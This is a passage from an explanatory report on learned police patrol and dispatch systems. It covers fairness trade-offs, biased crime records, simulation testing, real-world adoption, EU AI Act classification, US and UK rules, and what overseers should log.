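| Patrol relative to crime | 9 and 3 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 3.3 and 8.2 | 6.4% and 3.0% |
| Response time | 4 and 8 | 7.5 and 1.3 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 2.9% and 8.0% |
| Discovery probability | 7 and 5 | 4.3 and 2.0 | 3.8 and 6.3 | 5.0% and 5.0% |

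The amount of patrol relative to crime depends on the number of offences, response time on the size of the area, and discovery probability on the number of residents. Area A has 75 percent of the crime, 33 percent of the land and 58 percent of the people, so no split of patrol units can satisfy all three aims. Doubling the number of units would shorten every drive, but each aim would still require the same split as before.

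The 7–5 split also gives both areas the same patrol per resident, which is the goal of Mohler and colleagues' penalty. If officers could instead identify offenders perfectly, as in Elzayn and colleagues' main model, equal discovery probability would require roughly the 9–3 split. Which split is fair therefore depends partly on how police are assumed to find offenders.

Only the 9–3 split depends on crime counts. If victims reported 60 percent of crimes in A and 30 percent in B, the records would show 18 and 3, and dividing the units in proportion would give B fewer than two instead of three. A planner who doubts the crime data has a practical reason to choose an aim that doesn't depend on them, though B would then get more patrol per crime than A.

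The choice also affects how much accuracy is lost by increasing fairness. Semsar and colleagues found no consistent relationship in Baltimore between accuracy and the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods, whereas the Indianapolis study found a clear trade-off. The two studies used different cities, methods and measures of fairness, so neither result establishes how much accuracy is lost in general.

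### Testing against more than the crime map

A target map can be checked against other independent data besides victim surveys. For gunfire, Wheeler suggests using acoustic sensors instead of reported crime, though this works only where a city has installed them. These sources have their own errors, but a patrol policy that does well on both police records and independent data is less likely to have learned only where people call the police.

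Planners can also train and test the policy under several assumptions about reporting. Suppose three cells have 30, 12 and 8 recorded crimes, and the reporting rate in each could be between 20 and 40 percent. The first cell has between 75 and 150 offences, the second 30 to 60 and the third 20 to 40. The first cell has the most crime under every assumption, but the order of the other two is uncertain. The threshold for the large bonus in Málaga would separate those two cells. A safer reward would treat them alike until exploration or a survey provided better evidence.

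FairSense (She et al.) is designed for this kind of test and doesn't require an exact model of the city. In its policing example, the assumption that mattered most was how much crime police discover outside the hot spots, so a police force could start by measuring that.

Simulated tests should also last as long as the planned use, because the rankings Semsar and colleagues found changed over 300 days. They recommend that cities and residents run such tests before adopting a system. They also suggest that Baltimore list the neighbourhoods its forecasts are likely to overrate or underrate, but their simulation can't supply a reliable list because it treats the city's records as complete.

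*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* presents a Bolivian simulation that labels its inputs by source. A national survey supplies the victimisation rate and the share of victims who formally report the crime, about 17 percent. The survey can't measure how policing affects crime, so those estimates come from other research. A patrol simulator with similar labels would let a police force check which conclusions depend on local data and which depend on estimates from other research.

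### Should police be the ones to respond?

In all the patrol and dispatch systems described so far, the program can only move, hold or send patrol units, so the best policy it can find is always some arrangement of police. It can't recommend street lighting or send a mental health worker unless the designer adds those actions. Changing the reward doesn't add them, and a fairness constraint only changes how the policing is distributed.

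The same amount of patrol may also affect neighbourhoods differently. Semsar and colleagues discuss Michelle Alexander's argument in *The New Jim Crow* that residents of White neighbourhoods often see police as bringing safety, while aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods cause fear and anxiety. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* found racial disparities even in New York officers' low-level investigative encounters. A reward that counts only minutes of police presence would score them all equally.

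Supporters of better allocation reply that, as long as a city has patrol officers, someone must decide where they go. Wheeler, in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, argues that people can adjust an algorithm to their aims once they define fairness. Mohler and colleagues add that poor neighbourhoods can have too little policing as well as too much, with officers rushing from call to call and residents waiting for help. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *WFA Summary 02.22* (2023) describes a model for Chicago that moves officers to areas struggling to answer emergency calls, to reduce the imbalance between neighbourhoods.

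Extra patrol doesn't have to lead to many arrests, either. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in long-term ones. Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols.

The reply is most convincing for calls where someone has asked for police and needs them. It is weaker for preventive patrol, where lighting or community work might achieve the same result with fewer stops. The Bolivian simulation can compare policing with such alternatives, but the comparison depends on the effects its designers assume.

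*Scaling the Queue* involved affected residents in designing its reward. A city could do the same for dispatch and, before training a program to answer calls, ask residents which ones should go to police at all.

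## Are such systems in use, and which laws apply to them?

The studies of learned police patrol described so far all took place in simulation, so they are not evidence that any police force uses such a policy. A force could be using one without having published anything about it.

Police use plenty of other software to guide patrols, and suppliers often call it AI. That label can cover a map of past burglaries, a forecast of next week's, a route finder or a rule that sends the nearest free car. None of these needs reinforcement learning. A policy learned by reinforcement learning always has a reward, so a buyer can start by asking the supplier what the reward is.

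### What police have adopted

*Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes a live demonstration of the force's Smart Security Mapping Platform. The platform shows emergency reports as they reach the operations room, suggests where to position patrol cars, and suggests the quickest routes given traffic and road access. If a second emergency comes in while an area's car is busy, operators can split the area into smaller sections and have neighbouring cars cover them.

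The platform uses about five years of records, including how quickly patrols arrived and how long they stayed. Ali's account doesn't explain how the platform calculates its suggestions, so it doesn't establish that any reinforcement learning is involved. Ordinary mapping and routing software can make suggestions of this kind. The mapping technology comes from Esri, where Wilson and colleagues built their patrol simulator, but that doesn't show that Dubai uses their method.

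Some of the problems with learned systems could arise in Dubai anyway. Officers look for places with repeated fights or thefts and may send extra patrols there. This could create a feedback loop if the incident counts include fights that patrols came across. The force also has a three-minute target for emergencies, and scoring patrols by it would have the drawbacks of any threshold penalty.

Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026) lists autonomous patrols among the possibilities for 2040, not as current practice.

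In Singapore, the secrecy that led Joe and colleagues to use synthetic incidents also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether the police have adopted any of their work.

American police have used crime forecasts for much longer. In 2009, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop predictive models, according to the R Street Institute. PredPol became the best-known product, but it marked boxes on a map and left officers to choose their routes. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when its engineers moved to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors.

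SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab and developed it into a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. Planning patrols from a forecast is closer to what these studies cover than drawing a map is, but it is reinforcement learning only if the program learns from the results of a series of patrol decisions.

Much of the recent growth in American police AI is in tasks unrelated to patrol routes. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments using AI to draft reports and to search body-camera footage and case files.

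In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an interactive map, to be ready by 2030, that would predict where crime is likely to happen across England and Wales. This is a forecasting project, but a learned patrol policy could use the map as its target map.

### What the European ban covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes extra duties on others that it classifies as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d), in force since February 2025, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their personal data.

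A patrol policy usually doesn't make predictions about individuals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* places location-based forecasts outside the ban, and one of its examples closely resembles a target map. In that example, a program scores areas of a city by past crime rates and other information, such as street maps, and police use the scores to decide where to send more or fewer patrols. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban doesn't cover crime forecasting as a whole.

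Place-based prediction can become person-based when an area's score becomes part of a person's profile. Suppose a patrol program gives a district a high crime score and a second program uses it to rate residents as likely offenders. The Commission's guidelines treat such a system as person-based, so the ban could apply. If an officer stops someone just because the person is in a hot spot, no AI system has assessed that person, and the ordinary law on police stops applies instead.

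These guidelines, published in February 2025, aren't binding, as Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes.

### Dispatch is high-risk, but patrol routing may not be

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) includes systems that dispatch police and other emergency services or rank emergencies by priority. Point 6 covers law enforcement, but its entries on risk and profiling concern people. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission therefore excludes programs that only score neighbourhoods for crime. It also excludes programs that schedule patrol shifts, which it considers administrative.

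Applying the draft to the systems described earlier, as if a European police force had adopted them, gives roughly these results:

| System | What it decides | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Repasky and colleagues (Atlanta) | Which unit answers a call, and where free units move | High-risk |
| Joe and colleagues (Singapore) | Which unit answers, when it leaves, and how patrols change | High-risk |
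| Palma-Borda and colleagues (Málaga) | Where foot patrols go to prevent crime | Not high-risk |
| Roy and Srivastava | Where cars park, based on past emergency calls | Unclear |

The experiments probably fall outside the AI Act, which exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

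Parking patrol cars is the difficult case because no call has come in yet. The draft guidelines cover forecasts under point 5(d) only if they are specifically meant to decide when or where to dispatch emergency services. Two of the Commission's examples, both about firefighting, suggest where the boundary lies. A system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk. A system that interprets weather data to help position firefighters before a probable emergency is exempt if human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.

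By analogy, a program that tells each idle police car where to wait looks high-risk, while a weekly map of expected calls that a commander uses to plan a shift looks exempt. Many products will fall between these two.

A police force can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a dispatcher approve every recommendation, because the Commission's draft treats human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems. A supplier can claim an exemption only by showing that the program does a limited task, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't profile people.

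A supplier who sold the patrol and dispatch parts separately, but for use together, would also struggle to argue that only the dispatch part was high-risk. Under the draft, several AI systems are assessed as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. In the Atlanta method, the patrol network determines which cars are near a caller, and the dispatch networks choose among them.

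The Act's strictest duties therefore cover dispatch but not preventive patrol, which is more affected by errors in crime records. These duties probably would not apply to the Málaga policy, because it directs officers to places instead of assessing people.

This is because a dispatching error can leave someone in immediate danger without help, while the law-enforcement entries are mainly about systems that affect particular people. But patrols also affect particular people once officers start stopping them. European and national laws on data protection, police powers and criminal procedure still apply to a system that isn't high-risk.

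The classification could also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the draft isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the privacy-software company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What the duties require, and from when

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including dispatch. The duties apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police dispatch system introduced in 2027 could therefore run for almost three years before it had to comply.

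Reinforcement learning makes the phrase "significant changes" hard to apply. A supplier might retrain a policy every month on new travel times without changing anything else. Replacing the reward would seem a bigger change, even if the screens and the neural network looked the same. In the Singapore formula, for example, a new score for late responses would change how much patrol the program gives up to arrive on time.

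The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of that part of the Act, sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. A police force would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act
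- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- check that the system is in the EU's database, and not use it otherwise

The duty to inform workers matters here because a dispatch program gives officers their assignments. The duty on input data is harder to interpret because call records represent the people who call but not everyone who needs help, and it isn't obvious which group the data should represent.

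The monitoring duty doesn't cover a police force's sensitive operational data. This exemption is reasonable for the current positions of patrol cars, but reading it broadly could keep much of the useful evidence from suppliers and regulators.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier for a police force to test whether patrols concentrate on an ethnic group. Such a test may need data on ethnicity, which European law normally restricts. The Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems, if it is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards. A police force could therefore test a preventive patrol policy in this way, although the high-risk rules would not require it to.

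### American and British rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and city police departments work under local, state and constitutional rules. Watford reports that state legislatures and police departments are still developing rules for AI in public safety, and that some departments rely on internal policies or guidance specific to one supplier. The federal government's 2025 guidance on the use of AI is for federal agencies, so it doesn't govern how city police departments allocate patrols.

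Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020 except with specific city council approval, and New Orleans and Oakland followed within a year. These bans matter most for programs that forecast where crime will happen, which a rule that sends the nearest free car to a caller does not do.

A learned patrol policy is harder to classify. The Málaga target map contains only past crimes, so a supplier could argue that the program makes no forecasts. But rewarding visits to places with many past crimes makes sense only if more crime is likely there. A city could settle the question by extending its ban to any program that uses crime records to choose patrol locations. That would also cover simple hot-spot policing based on a spreadsheet, which the city might want to keep.

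Constitutional law offers limited help to residents who think a program sends too many patrols to their neighbourhood. A US equal protection claim generally requires proof that officials intended to discriminate, and unequal results aren't enough by themselves. A reward that leaves out race but relies on distorted records could produce very unequal patrols without anyone intending it.

British law puts more emphasis on checking in advance. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased.

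That case concerned a system that identifies people, but the duty also covers decisions about where officers go. A force that bought a learned patrol policy could hardly rely on the supplier's assurance that the program doesn't use race, since the Oakland study found unequal results from location data alone. A force that has properly considered the effects can still concentrate officers where it thinks violence is highest, because the duty doesn't require equal patrols.

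Britain also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing what a public body's algorithm does and what data it uses. The government introduced it for central departments, and police forces can use it voluntarily.

### What an overseer would need to see

General duties on logs and data don't specify what to record about a learned patrol policy. The most useful document is the reward formula, with every constant and the date of each change. A councillor can understand that a late response scores half as much as one on time, but would learn almost nothing from the neural network's millions of numbers. In Málaga, a councillor could also see from the formula that the reward jumps at the threshold for the large bonus.

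The disclosure should include how the supplier chose the final version of the policy, because the measure used for that choice can leave out lost calls even when the reward includes them, as in Repasky and colleagues' grid tests.

For the target map, an overseer needs to know:

- which years and offences it includes, and how much weight each offence has
- what share of the records came from victims and what share from patrols
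- how many records had no usable location
- when the map was last updated

These figures indicate which maps need the closest checking, such as one made mostly from drug arrests, but not how much crime is missing.

A log of recommendations should record the data the program had at the time, the options it compared, their scores and the one it recommended. It should also record what the dispatcher did, any reason for overriding the program, and when a unit arrived. The log should include calls that never got a unit.

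Totals can hide the most important overrides. Suppose dispatchers override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, or 5 percent:

| Area | Recommendations | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| B | 100 | 41 | 41% |

The overall rate suggests that the program works well, but in area B dispatchers reject two recommendations in five. They may know about a bridge closure that isn't in the program's data, or they may be reluctant to send cars to that area. The recorded reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

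A low override rate is also ambiguous, because busy dispatchers may accept whatever appears on the screen. To check, the police could take a small random sample of non-urgent calls and ask dispatchers to make their own choice before seeing the recommendation. If their choices often differed from the program's in the sample, but they almost never overrode it on other calls, their approval would be a weak safeguard.

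Police should also use GPS to record how long units actually spent in each area, since officers don't always follow a plan. Suppose a program recommends 100 hours of patrol in each of two areas, but officers spend 130 hours in the first and 70 in the second. They discover 26 offences in the first area and 14 in the second. Both areas yield one discovery per five hours of actual patrol, but the first looks almost twice as productive if the rate is calculated from the recommended hours. Without the GPS records, the next version of the policy could be trained on this false difference.

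Residents would probably also find visits by area the most meaningful figures. For each district, a police force could publish patrol hours per resident, stops, arrests, waiting times and the number of calls that got no response. It should wait before publishing detailed patrol times, because offenders could use them to work out when police are likely to be around. An independent auditor could have the full logs sooner, under confidentiality rules.

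Six months of logs, the European minimum, may not be enough. In Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore, the most accurate forecasting method changed over 300 days. An auditor with only the last six months of logs couldn't compare the beginning and end of a 300-day period, or one summer with the next. The Act requires police to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. A force that regularly retrains its policy therefore has good reason to keep them for several years, along with each version of the reward and the target map.
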